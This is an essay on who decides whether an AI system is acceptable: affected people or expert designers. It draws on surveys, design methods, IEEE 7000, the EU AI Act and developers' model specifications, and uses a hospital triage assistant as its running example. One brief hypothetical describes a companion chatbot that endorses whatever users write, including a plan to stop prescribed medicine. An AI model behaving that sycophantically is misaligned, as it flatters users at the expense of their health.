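# Who decides whether an AI system is acceptable: the people affected or expert designers

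## What it means for an AI system to be accepted or acceptable

An AI system can count as acceptable because the people who use it or live with its effects accept it, or because it meets criteria that ethicists, engineers and regulators set in advance. Employers, governments and AI developers appeal to both standards, often without saying which one they mean, and a system can meet one but not the other.

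Suppose a hospital installs an AI assistant in its emergency department. The software reads each arriving patient's complaint, age, pulse and blood pressure, and ranks everyone in the waiting room by urgency. Nurses enter the readings, see the ranked list and can move a patient up or down. A design team chose which data the assistant uses and how it weighs the risk of missing an emergency against longer waits for everyone else. An ethics board reviewed a trial on old cases, checked whether errors affected some groups of patients more than others, and approved the system. Patients had no part in designing, approving or operating it, and someone with a vague stomach ache may be moved down the list without knowing that software did it.

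Acceptance means that people approve of an AI system, tolerate it or use it willingly. This is a descriptive matter, which a survey or a few weeks of observation can establish. Acceptability is whether the system deserves to be accepted, which is a normative matter. Concluding that a hospital is right to use an AI assistant because its nurses like it requires a further premise about what makes a system deserve acceptance. That premise might be that a system deserves acceptance if the nurses and patients approve of it, but somebody still has to argue for it.

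*Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) draws a similar distinction. Taebi defines social acceptance as the fact that a community accepts or merely tolerates a new technology, and ethical acceptability as a reflection on the moral issues the technology raises. Experts can accept a technology too, so the distinction does not assign acceptance to the public and acceptability to experts. An ethics board's vote on an AI assistant for a hospital ward shows whether its members accept the assistant, but they can be wrong about whether it deserves its place there, just as the nurses can.

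### Users and affected persons

The nurses are users, meaning people who operate an AI system or talk to it. The patients are affected persons, a wider group that includes anyone whose life the system changes, whether or not they use it. The nurses are also affected persons, since the ranking changes their workload and how much their judgement counts.

A patient who dislikes a hospital's triage assistant can't delete it, as he could a translation app. If he never learns that the assistant exists, the hospital can't infer from his lack of complaints what he would accept.

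Surveys can measure part of this difference. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) recruited 197 people and showed each of them five of ten possible AI uses. For each use, they asked two questions: whether a technology like this should be developed, and whether the respondent would use it if it existed. Someone might not want an AI lawyer but see no reason to keep others from having one. The second question fits poorly for one of the ten uses, an AI that determines who is eligible for government programmes, because a person applying for benefits may have nowhere else to go.

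### Four combinations

A system can be accepted without being acceptable, and vice versa. The easy case is a system that is both, such as an app that suggests healthier substitutes for dishes a person already likes. Mun and colleagues included such an app as a low-risk use under the European Union's AI Act. Their respondents accepted personal uses of this kind more readily than AI in professional roles, and acceptance fell as the risk level rose.

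A companion chatbot might agree with everything its users write, including one user's plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and its users might rate it highly for this. They would accept the chatbot, but it is hard to see how it could be acceptable.

A system can also be acceptable but not accepted. An example would be a program that checks breast scans after a radiologist has read them. It finds tumours the radiologist missed and leaves the decision to the radiologist, but many patients refuse it because they do not want a machine involved. Finally, a system can be neither accepted nor acceptable, as with software that guesses employees' moods from their webcams and sends the guesses to their managers. The staff hate it, and the vendor has no evidence that the guesses are right.

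Some readers will want to classify one or two of these examples differently. The patients who refuse the scanning program may have a valid objection if a hospital owes them a purely human examination. Mun and colleagues found that people reasoned from rules, such as the need for a human in certain roles, more often when they rejected an AI use than when they accepted one, and evidence of accuracy does not address an objection of that sort. The disagreement about the chatbot is deeper. Anyone who thinks informed acceptance makes a system acceptable will call the example unfair, because many users would stop accepting the chatbot if they understood what it was doing. The triage assistant may belong in two categories at once, if the nurses accept it and the patients, once they hear of it, do not.

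### Adoption, trust, consent and resignation

Acceptance is most often confused with adoption, which means only that people have started using a system. An employee who must use a tool has adopted it without necessarily accepting it.

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an in-house AI assistant. First-time use rose after the mandate, but query counts bunched at the threshold, and 31 percent of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The firm later revised the incentives and cut the target to 100. Query volume fell by 30 percent. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for about nine-tenths of the fall, and the change in genuine work queries was too small to distinguish from zero. A manager who looked only at the original usage figures would have concluded that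 the tool was popular, but the figures don't show what employees thought of it. Some who padded their counts may have liked the assistant but not needed it 200 times a month.

The problem is older than generative AI. *Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002), a field study at a bank, found that the relationships in standard models of technology acceptance change when an employer requires employees to use a system. This makes sense because people with no choice will use a system whether or not it seems useful or easy to use.

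Trust is narrower than acceptance. Trusting a system means expecting it to do its job well without someone checking. A nurse might distrust the triage assistant's rankings and still accept it, because she can override it and finds the list a useful starting point. The website Nurse.org, in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, reported that 53 percent of nurses who use AI trust it for patient care, against 12 percent of nurses who do not use it. So nearly half of those using it did not say they trust it. The gap between the groups may exist because good experience or mere familiarity builds trust, or because nurses who already trusted AI were more likely to start using it.

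Consent is permission from a particular person, and it counts only if that person knows what the permission covers and is free to refuse. A community can accept a project without giving this kind of consent. Taebi cites a case, first described by Wigley and Shrader-Frechette, in which a company asked communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" and never told them that the plant would enrich uranium. The communities apparently did nominate sites. Taebi holds that people have a moral right to be informed about risks that others impose on them and to consent to them, but also discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that informed consent gives every individual a veto, which is unrealistic for a project that affects many people together. The triage assistant raises the same problem, because its ranking has to include everybody and one patient cannot opt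 out without shifting the others. Nor can anyone ask an unconscious patient for permission.

That leaves resignation, which is hard to distinguish from acceptance because acceptance includes toleration, and a person who tolerates a system may have real complaints about it. Someone who tolerates the assistant has weighed the complaints and decided they can live with it, while someone who is resigned to it would still reject it if they thought objecting would change anything. Both keep quiet, so an observer cannot tell them apart without asking. There is reason to suspect that resignation is fairly common at work. In a report by Gallup and Jobs for the Future, more than half of employees said they have less say than they want over new technology at work, according to a November 2026 Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

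### Two traditions and one muddled vocabulary

The study of acceptance comes largely from research on information systems. In the 1980s Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model, which explains why individuals take up a tool, and a large literature followed, aimed at getting more people to use new systems. The study of acceptability comes from the ethics of technology and design, where philosophers ask whether a technology is morally desirable and how engineers can build values such as justice into it before anyone uses it. According to Taebi, philosophers took several of their criteria for risky technology from biomedical ethics, including voluntariness, informed consent and fair compensation. Taebi also complains that decision-makers often treat public opposition as an obstacle, and so ask how to secure acceptance when they should ask why people withhold it.

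Researchers do not keep the two words apart. Moesker, Pesch and Doorn (2024), in *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability*, ran six searches for papers on energy technologies, looked at the ten most cited results of each, and followed up further conceptual papers from there. They found that many authors define neither word or use them interchangeably, and that those who do offer definitions disagree from field to field:

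| Field | Acceptance | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Social studies | A positive response to a project, or tolerance of it; in newer work, a complex process of social change | A group's process of evaluating a project, or an individual's attitude towards it |
| Ethics of technology | The fact that a community accepts or tolerates a technology | A moral judgement about how things ought to be |
| Innovation studies | Actual, measurable use | Willingness to use a technology, or how appropriate and desirable stakeholders find it |

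A report that "acceptability is high" could therefore mean that ethicists found no serious objection, or that customers expect to buy the product. Moesker and colleagues think that each meaning serves its own field, and they ask researchers to state whether they are studying whole systems, social groups or individuals. That is sensible advice for energy research, but the vocabulary of innovation studies is inadequate for the question of who decides. Both of its terms describe what users and other stakeholders think or do, so it has no word for the judgement that these people are mistaken.

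The survey was not systematic and covered only energy, so it cannot show how common the confusion is elsewhere, but it does occur in research on AI. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports average public ratings of AI applications and treats any score from 4 to 7 as some degree of acceptable. A company that inspects an AI employee's internal decision-making without informing the AI scored 4.12, just within that range. An organisation that forces an AI system to work beyond its safety parameters scored 1.61. In Taebi's terms, these ratings measure acceptance and do not show whether the inspection is permissible. Mun and colleagues likewise use "acceptability" for their respondents' own judgements.

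### Who judges, when, and with what authority

Separating "accepted" from "acceptable" splits the dispute over who decides into questions that people can answer differently, including whose judgement counts. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, has called for nurses to have more input on whether and how hospitals deploy AI. The California Nurses Association, which belongs to the same union, goes further. *Nurses have a deep distrust of AI*, in Healthcare IT News, reported its demand that workers "be empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed". Giving input is very different from deciding, but neither demand gives the patient in ninth place a say of his own.

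Whether an AI system is judged acceptable can depend on who is asked. In *Why office workers are turning against AI*, the journalist Merchant (2026) discusses an analysis by the job-review site Glassdoor in which the people who wrote most positively about AI at work were overwhelmingly in leadership roles. Glassdoor reviewers are not a random sample, but a company that consults only its directors about a new AI system would probably get a more favorable answer than its staff would give.

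It also matters when people judge a system. The ethics board judged the triage assistant before any nurse had used it on a live patient. *Technology acceptability, acceptance and adoption* (2019), a review of mobile health research, notes that researchers may want to measure people's views before use, on first use and after some period of use. People asked before use have only a description to judge. After a period of use, they know the system and their acceptance has formed in the course of real work (situated acceptance), but by then the hospital has paid for the software and retrained its staff, so refusing it is expensive. Moesker and colleagues cite a warning by Cowell and co-authors that "people accept all sorts of unwanted outcomes" once a technology is in place.

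The hardest question is whether a person's judgement of an AI system is only evidence about whether the system is acceptable, or settles the matter. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* describes a 2024 survey of 2,300 of the union's members in which about half said their facilities use AI to score acuity, meaning how much care a patient needs. About two-thirds of nurses said the computer's score did not match their own assessment. If the nurses' judgement is evidence, the mismatch is a reason to check the scores against what later happened to the patients, and the check might show that the scores were right. That check would be unnecessary if the nurses' judgement settled whether the software is acceptable.

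The ethics board's approval could likewise be strong evidence that an assistant is acceptable, or it could settle the question. Taebi and the philosopher Ibo van de Poel both warn against equating acceptance with acceptability, but hold that each is relevant to the other. Approval and refusal need not carry equal weight. A person could consistently hold that the hospital must withdraw an assistant that patients reject after learning how it works, whatever the board concluded, and that an assistant patients like may still be too dangerous to use.

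## How experts set criteria for acceptable AI

The ethics board that reviewed the hospital's triage assistant needed requirements to check it against. Requirements that experts, including a developer's own staff, set for a system in advance are called expert design criteria. Many begin as a single word, such as privacy or fairness, which is too vague to test software against. Someone has to work out what the word means for this system in this hospital, and much of the moral judgement is made at that step.

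### From a value to a testable requirement

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes a tool for this, the values hierarchy, which has three levels. The top level contains values, the most general descriptions of what is morally desirable. The middle level contains norms, which specify what respecting a value means in a particular setting. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough for an engineer to build and a tester to check.

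Designers first have to decide what they mean by a value such as privacy. Van de Poel finds at least three meanings of informational privacy in the moral and legal literature. It can mean secrecy, where others do not know the information. It can mean control, where people decide what to share, with whom and for what purpose. This idea underlies informed consent in European data protection law. Or it can mean what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, where information is shared only as the norms of the setting allow. For example, most people think it is appropriate for their doctor, but not their employer, to have their medical data.

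Van de Poel works out what each meaning would imply for a health app. For the triage assistant, they might lead to requirements like these:

| Meaning of privacy | Norm | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Hold as little about each patient as the ranking needs | Delete all readings after 30 days | Search the database on day 31 |
| Control | Reuse readings only with the patient's permission | Record each patient's choice and let them change it | Withdraw a test patient's permission and check that her readings leave the training data |
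| Contextual integrity | Readings reach only the staff who treat the patient | Limit access to emergency department accounts | Try to open the list from a billing account |

An assistant that kept patients' readings for ten years and showed them only to the treating staff would meet the standard of contextual integrity but fail the deletion test. A hospital that defines privacy as patients' control over their data also needs a rule for unconscious patients. If the ethics board reports that the assistant "protects privacy", patients learn little unless the board also says which definition of privacy it used.

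Logic alone does not determine which norm to draw from a value, or which design requirements to draw from a norm. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, gives a worked example for autonomy. One norm in it is that designers should not steer users' decisions, and the requirements listed for that norm are to reveal every option, give information about each and show the pros and cons. Another team could accept the same norm and leave out the pros and cons, because whoever writes them can steer the user.

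Designers can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up, by asking what a requirement is for. A nurse who cannot open a patient's readings from the next ward could ask this about the rule that restricts access. If the only answer is that the rule saves the IT department work, it does not belong under privacy.

The levels require different knowledge. Defining privacy doesn't require knowledge of emergency medicine, but choosing when to delete a patient's readings does, because staff may need them if the patient returns. A hospital could therefore have a few specialists define privacy and then consult its nurses at length about the deletion date.

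### Consulting stakeholders and keeping the design

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began to develop for computer systems in the 1980s, involves other people earlier. A team moves back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, it works out who has a stake in the technology, which values are involved and what they mean. In the empirical investigation, it studies the people concerned through interviews, surveys or observation. In the technical investigation, it examines how existing technology helps or hinders those values and what the team could build instead.

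Friedman's group applied the method to cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The value at stake was informed consent. The group divided "informed" into disclosure and comprehension, and "consent" into voluntariness, competence and agreement. It examined how well existing browsers met these conditions, then designed and tested changes to the Mozilla browser. Separating the conditions is useful because a browser can fail them in different ways. A browser that accepts cookies silently discloses nothing. If it instead interrupts the user at every cookie, it discloses plenty, but people learn to click the warnings away unread.

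The method counts a system's users as direct stakeholders and the other people it affects as indirect stakeholders, so a team that follows it must consider others besides the nurses who use the system.

A technique called value dams and flows can give a minority something close to a veto. The team first removes any feature to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly object (a dam), then favours the remaining features that many people like (flows). If 5 percent of patients strongly objected to a triage assistant reading their psychiatric history, the team would drop that feature even if everyone else would allow it.

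The design team still frames the questions. It decides which features to ask about, whom to invite and whether 5 percent is enough to make a dam, and it may never ask whether the hospital should have a triage assistant at all. The team also judges the answers, since Van de Poel holds that designers should not take stakeholders' values at face value. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, for example, but that does not make discrimination a moral value. He adds that this doesn't entitle designers or their clients to define the values themselves, and suggests that the scrutiny could be a joint moral deliberation. In a design project, however, the team or whoever pays it will usually organise that deliberation.

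Critics have objected to the method for opposing reasons. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argue that a team that starts with a list of values may miss the ones that matter to the people it studies. The team would have to listen more before settling on any values to avoid this. Noëmi Manders-Huits objects that the method's definition of values, roughly what people consider important in life, confuses preferences with moral values. Her objection could be met only with a moral standard independent of what the team hears. Friedman and her co-author David Hendry have since committed the method to at least three universal values: human well-being, justice and dignity. This partly answers Manders-Huits but fixes more values in advance.

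Letting stakeholders negotiate would not remove the problem. Van de Poel warns that their compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised people or future generations. The powerful can then accept a design that is still morally unacceptable. In the hospital, administrators and senior doctors would attend every meeting, but patients probably would not.

### IEEE 7000

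IEEE 7000 sets out a standard procedure for conducting and recording this kind of inquiry. The engineering association IEEE published it in 2021 after about five years of work, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022.

An organisation first describes the planned system, its setting, its stakeholders and how much control the organisation has over outside partners. It then explores the values at stake from several moral perspectives. The team asks what harms and benefits the system would bring to direct and indirect stakeholders (utilitarianism), what long use might do to people's character (virtue ethics) and which moral duties the system touches (duty ethics). It also considers the ethical traditions of the culture where the system will run. The team groups the answers by value, ranks the groups and derives "ethical value requirements" from them, which can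 be technical or organisational. It then uses a risk analysis to turn these into system requirements. A simple threat analysis is enough for a low-risk system, but a high-risk one needs a more detailed impact assessment.

For the triage assistant, the question about character might reveal a problem that an accuracy check would not. Nurses who always see the computer's ranking first could lose the habit of judging patients by looking at them. The ethical value requirement would be that nurses keep exercising their own judgement. A matching system requirement would be that the software hides the ranking until the nurse has entered her own urgency estimate. Because the organisation documents each step, an auditor who wonders why the ranking is hidden can trace the feature back to the worry about nurses' skill.

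The standard governs how an organisation reaches and records its priorities, so a company could follow the procedure fully and still rank its values poorly. The organisation's leaders have a large say because they must take part throughout. Value-based engineering, a method that puts the standard into practice, adds principles to restrain them. Under these principles, organisations should include critical voices, publish their value priorities and be willing to give up an investment if they can't resolve the ethical concerns. An organisation unwilling to give up an investment could use the process to improve a system but not to reject it.

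### Eleven principles and what they leave open

Designers who don't want to start from nothing can take their values from a published list. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, collected 84 documents of this kind and found eleven principles in them:

| Principle | Guidelines that include it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
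| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in every document. Guidelines that named the same principle often differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to put it into practice. The counts are also weak evidence of what the public values, since private companies and government agencies each produced more than a fifth of the documents.

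Critics usually object that the principles in such lists conflict and don't specify what to build. The hospital runs into both problems as soon as it tries to apply two principles at once. To find out whether the triage assistant misses more emergencies among patients of one ethnic group, the hospital needs to know patients' ethnicity. But if it understands privacy as secrecy, it shouldn't collect that information unless the ranking requires it, and the list includes no rule for deciding which principle takes priority.

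In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt explains why principles have worked better in medicine than in AI. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold them to account. He argues that AI development lacks all of these, so agreement on principles may hide deep disagreement about what to do.

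Van de Poel offers a partial answer, with four ways of handling a conflict between values. In the hospital they would look like this:

- The team could put privacy and fairness on a common scale, as in a cost-benefit analysis, and look for the best total.
- It could set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets both.
- It could specify one of the values differently. If privacy means contextual integrity, a separate audit team might hold the ethnicity data while the assistant and the nurses never see it.
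- It could look for a new design in which the conflict does not arise.

European legislators have dealt with a similar conflict by changing the rules on data. Amendments in force since July extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

These strategies identify the choices a team faces, but the team still has to make them. Someone must set the minimum for fairness, or decide how much privacy to give up for a given gain in fairness. Van de Poel's approach therefore does more to address the complaint that designers can't tell from principles what to build than to settle who should decide.

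Other work extends the task beyond the design stage. Ball and Helliwell's 2025 model covers ethics in the deployment of AI as well as in its design and development. Van de Poel likewise wants designers to test prototypes and to keep monitoring a product in use, because some consequences appear only then. His example is Google Glass, which had a camera built into a pair of glasses. People felt that it intruded on their privacy even when it was not recording, a problem that a review board using a data protection checklist could have missed. Its designers therefore had to consider privacy of space as well as of information.

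### The AI Act's levels of risk

Regulators have to set criteria for a whole market at once. European legislators did this in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches different duties to each level.

In the AI Act, EU lawmakers banned the practices whose risks they considered unacceptable. One is using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so software for detecting moods from webcam footage would be illegal even in an office where the staff liked it. High-risk systems are legal if the provider manages the risks, uses suitable data, keeps records and makes human oversight possible. High-risk uses include emergency patient triage and public authorities' assessments of who is eligible for benefits. A provider of an ordinary chatbot mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.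 Providers of most other software, such as spam filters, have few or no specific duties. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

The people Mun and colleagues surveyed tended to agree with the legislators, but a system's legality under the Act does not depend on such agreement.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement, but in practice it is largely the provider, since companies may assess their own compliance for most of the listed high-risk uses. A hospital that uses a high-risk triage system must tell patients that the system helps to make decisions about them, and patients can ask for an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. However, the Act gives patients no general right to have their priority decided without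 the system.

Technical standards will fill in much of the detail, and companies that follow the official European ones can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the law. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from the national standards body Danish Standards, describes such standards as a way to translate legal requirements into concrete processes. In van de Poel's terms, legislators wrote the values and some of the norms, and the standards committees, which few patients will ever hear of, are now writing requirements for the entire market.

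In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that EU legislators conflated the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. The Act is supposed to promote trustworthy AI, and it tries to do so by making sure that the risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, they concluded that the EU had adopted a simplistic idea of trust and was overselling what regulation could achieve. They also warn that people's actual trust in a system may not match how trustworthy it is.

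A patient whose family the hospital treated badly has a reason to distrust its triage assistant that no assessment of the software would address. Another patient might trust the assistant completely because it carries a European conformity mark, even though it performs badly on people like her. Still, the argument of Laux and colleagues weakens the case for the label more than the case for sorting systems by risk, since a legislature could keep all four risk levels and stop promising that compliance will earn the public's trust.

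The Act's first major revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley dates to 27 July 2026, kept the levels. The revised Act keeps its risk-based approach, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. The biggest change was to the timetable. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The delay was partly to have standards and guidelines ready before the requirements apply, according to Danish Standards. Legislators also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or nude images of real people without their consent.

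Because of the delay, a hospital can run a triage assistant in December 2026 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although medical device and data protection laws still apply.

### The documents developers write for their own models

A general-purpose model can be used in a hospital, a school or a companion app, so its developer has to decide how it should behave towards almost anyone. OpenAI sets this out in its Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its MAI models in September 2026.

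Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote their companies' criteria for acceptable AI. Anthropic names Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, as its constitution's main author and credits her colleague Joe Carlsmith with significant parts. It also asked Claude models for feedback. OpenAI has changed some of its Model Spec after collecting public input. Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on its draft code of conduct. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company was not yet training models on the draft and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027.

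Users can change a model's behavior only where the developer allows it. In versions of the Model Spec from late 2025, OpenAI gave each instruction a level of authority. Neither users nor the businesses that build products on the model can override the rules at the highest level, which include a ban on helping make weapons of mass destruction. Businesses can change many other settings, and users can change what remains, such as the model's tone. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Users can ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there is no sign of danger. Businesses, which Anthropic calls operators, can widen or narrow these permissions, but they can't have Claude deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks.

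Microsoft's draft has a stricter order. The code ranks first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third, as the consultant Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. A model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. It must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors. It is also not supposed to cut corners to finish a job, even if the user would happily accept that. The draft covers only the MAI models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Hennis also points out that it does not change legal obligations, so a hospital that builds on an MAI model has the same duties under the AI Act as before.

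Anthropic's constitution leaves more unspecified than an ordinary list of requirements does. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly it sets out values and the reasons for them, and Anthropic expects Claude to work out what they require in each conversation. Claude therefore makes some of the decisions that a design team would otherwise make in advance. This may help in situations that nobody at Anthropic foresaw. It also makes the constitution harder to test, because a tester can't judge whether Claude gave the right weight to someone's autonomy by checking a fixed requirement, such as a deletion date.

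If the hospital built its triage assistant on one of these models, the hospital would be the operator and the nurse would be the user. The patient would be neither, because he gives the model no instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to avoid harming people outside the conversation, so his interests count. But he cannot change any settings, and the nurse can change only the ones that the developer and the hospital allow her to change.

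## The arguments for letting affected people judge

People who think patients should have a say in whether a hospital installs an AI triage assistant usually give one of three reasons: patients know things about being a patient that the designers don't, the hospital owes patients a justification for the rules it applies to them, or companies respond more readily to what people want than to what ethicists recommend. A person can accept one of these reasons and reject the others, and the reasons do not all support the same conclusion.

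### The argument from knowledge

1. Whether an AI system is acceptable depends at least partly on what it does to people.
2. What it does to them depends on the context of use, meaning the setting, task, relationships and rules within which people actually use it.
3. Designers cannot fully foresee that context, and the people in it know it best.
4. So the people in it are better placed than the designers to judge whether the system is acceptable.

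The first two premises are hard to dispute. A ranking that helps in a quiet rural hospital could do harm in a city hospital where the nurses have no time to override it. The third premise is more contentious. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, defend a version of it for language models, arguing that users are "uniquely positioned" to notice when a model's behaviour clashes with their values, because the clash arises during use. They asked 12 researchers from different disciplines to keep a diary of moments when a model helping with their research gave a response that did not fit, and then to discuss the entries in workshops. The participants mostly described unexpected replies and breakdowns in a task or conversation. They seldom described violations of an ethical principle, which a reviewer with a list of principles would look for.

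A study of people with depression gives a better idea of what affected people know. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Rodriguez and Shi (2025) built a chatbot called Zenny on OpenAI's GPT-4o and interviewed 17 people in the United States while they tried it. All had a clinician's diagnosis of depression and had used AI chatbots before. In sessions of about an hour, they worked through scenarios such as setting small goals or finding a new therapist. The research team, which included a clinical psychologist, had already tested Zenny on these scenarios to catch problematic answers.

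The participants still found faults, including advice that wasn't false but was no use to the person who received it. Zenny advised one participant to stay active, but they have fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, and can't be as active as they would like. Exercise is ordinary advice for depression, so a clinician checking the answers in advance would have had no reason to remove it. Zenny told another participant to look for a therapist through her insurer's website. She had already tried that, and in her experience insurers list the therapists in their network without knowing whether they are any good.

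Yoo and colleagues found in their interviews that participants valued information, emotional support, personalisation, privacy and crisis management. Personalisation and privacy conflict. Participants wanted the chatbot to learn more about them before it gave advice, but they feared what would happen if a company sold the details of their illness or let them leak. Some already disguised their questions to chatbots, for example by asking for "depression coping skills" without mentioning that they were depressed. A designer who started from the eleven principles in published AI guidelines would have thought of privacy but might have missed this conflict, because personalisation is not among the eleven.

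The main objection to this argument is that affected people cannot see some of the most important effects, and the same interviews support that objection. Participants rarely mentioned biased answers, which experts often raise. This is understandable, since a user sees only her own answers and would have to compare them with other people's to notice bias. Disguising a question may not hide an illness, because a model can infer it from the pattern of what someone asks. Participants were enthusiastic about Zenny, which one found "shockingly helpful", but the researchers hesitated to fully endorse such chatbots. In the hospital, a patient whom the assistant wrongly moves down the list may notice only that the wait is long.

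A defender of the argument can concede all this and reply that experts miss things too. Yoo and colleagues cite research by Khoo and others on privacy, in which experts concentrated on encryption and password strength while users worried about exploitative companies and breaches of health privacy law. The reply is fair, but if designers and affected people each know part of what matters, it follows only that designers should ask the affected people, not that the affected people should decide. A team could interview patients at length and then decide for itself.

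Arzberger and colleagues would answer that much of this knowledge is tacit. People act on values that they can't state until something violates them, so interviews before launch will not reveal them all. If that is right, affected people need to stay involved for as long as the system is in use. That would give them more influence than a single consultation, but not the final decision.

The evidence for the third premise is only suggestive. Arzberger and colleagues recruited through their own academic networks. Yoo and colleagues left out crisis scenarios to protect participants, and they interviewed nobody who avoids chatbots altogether. Spending an hour with a prepared scenario also differs from using a chatbot during a bad month. The interviews show that people with depression know things about chatbots that a careful team overlooked, but not how often this happens or how much harm that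 knowledge prevents.

### The argument from legitimacy

Suppose the designers did know everything about the waiting room. Many people would still object if the hospital imposed the assistant on patients without explaining itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system can apply rules that govern people's lives, such as who sees a doctor first.
2. Whoever imposes such rules on people must be able to justify the rules to them.
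3. A rule is justified to people only if they accept it, or would accept it under the right conditions.
4. So whether the system is acceptable depends on what the people it affects accept, or would accept.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. "Accept" and "would accept" sound similar, but they lead to very different procedures.

The simplest version of the argument is the all-affected principle from democratic theory, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, but doesn't require their agreement. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's code of law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all."

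The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), found a circularity in the usual version of the principle that people affected by a decision should help make it. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part. If a hospital's patients vote against a triage assistant, patients in the next town may never encounter it. If they vote for it and the vendor uses their approval to sell it in the next town, patients there will live with the result. Goodin proposes giving a vote, at least through representatives, to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many decisions means everyone in the world.

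*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but that under this reading the principle can't determine who belongs in which decision-making group, which was its original purpose. The paper also points out that even if people have a right to take part because their interests are at stake, they shouldn't obviously all have an equal vote, since some have much more at stake than others.

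Several defenders of the all-affected principle accept unequal influence. Fung and Gray give the example of parent–teacher associations, which are normally open to a school's parents and teachers but not to the whole neighbourhood. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, ties the right to inclusion to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. On his view, a patient whose heart attack the assistant might miss would have a much stronger claim to a say than a taxpayer who prefers another brand of software. People can also have influence without a vote. They might have a right to speak at a meeting, or the hospital might have to review how its decisions affect patients. Applying these ideas to an AI company also means extending the principle from governments to private organisations, which many of its defenders do but Dahl's classic formulation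 does not.

The all-affected principle supports giving the people affected by an AI system a say in the decision, but it doesn't show that a system they reject is unacceptable. A patient who argues against an AI assistant at a public meeting and loses the vote has had a say, and he still rejects the assistant.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas ties validity more closely to acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives his 1983 principle that norms are valid only if they "meet (or could meet) with the approval of all" as participants in a practical discourse. In such a discourse, anyone able to speak and act may join the argument, question any claim and express their needs, and nobody may coerce anyone else. Silence from patients who have never heard of the assistant, or from nurses who fear for their jobs, is not approval in this sense.

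The words "or could meet" make the approval partly hypothetical, but Habermas doesn't think a philosopher or an ethics board can work out the result alone. Habermas (1998) argues that a person who imagines himself in everyone else's place relies on their lives being more or less like his own. Where lives differ, each person has to test the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world. For example, someone without fibromyalgia may not see how the advice to stay active could harm someone who has it.

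Some AI researchers want to approximate the conversation among affected people when holding it would take too many resources. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems use less resource-intensive methods to estimate what the affected parties would agree to. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, call a related proposal a "soft" version of Habermas's programme, because the AI system anticipates people's objections. In the "hard" version, which Habermas prefers, people raise the objections themselves. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert also cite Flechtner's finding that simulations with current language models still fall short of the standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

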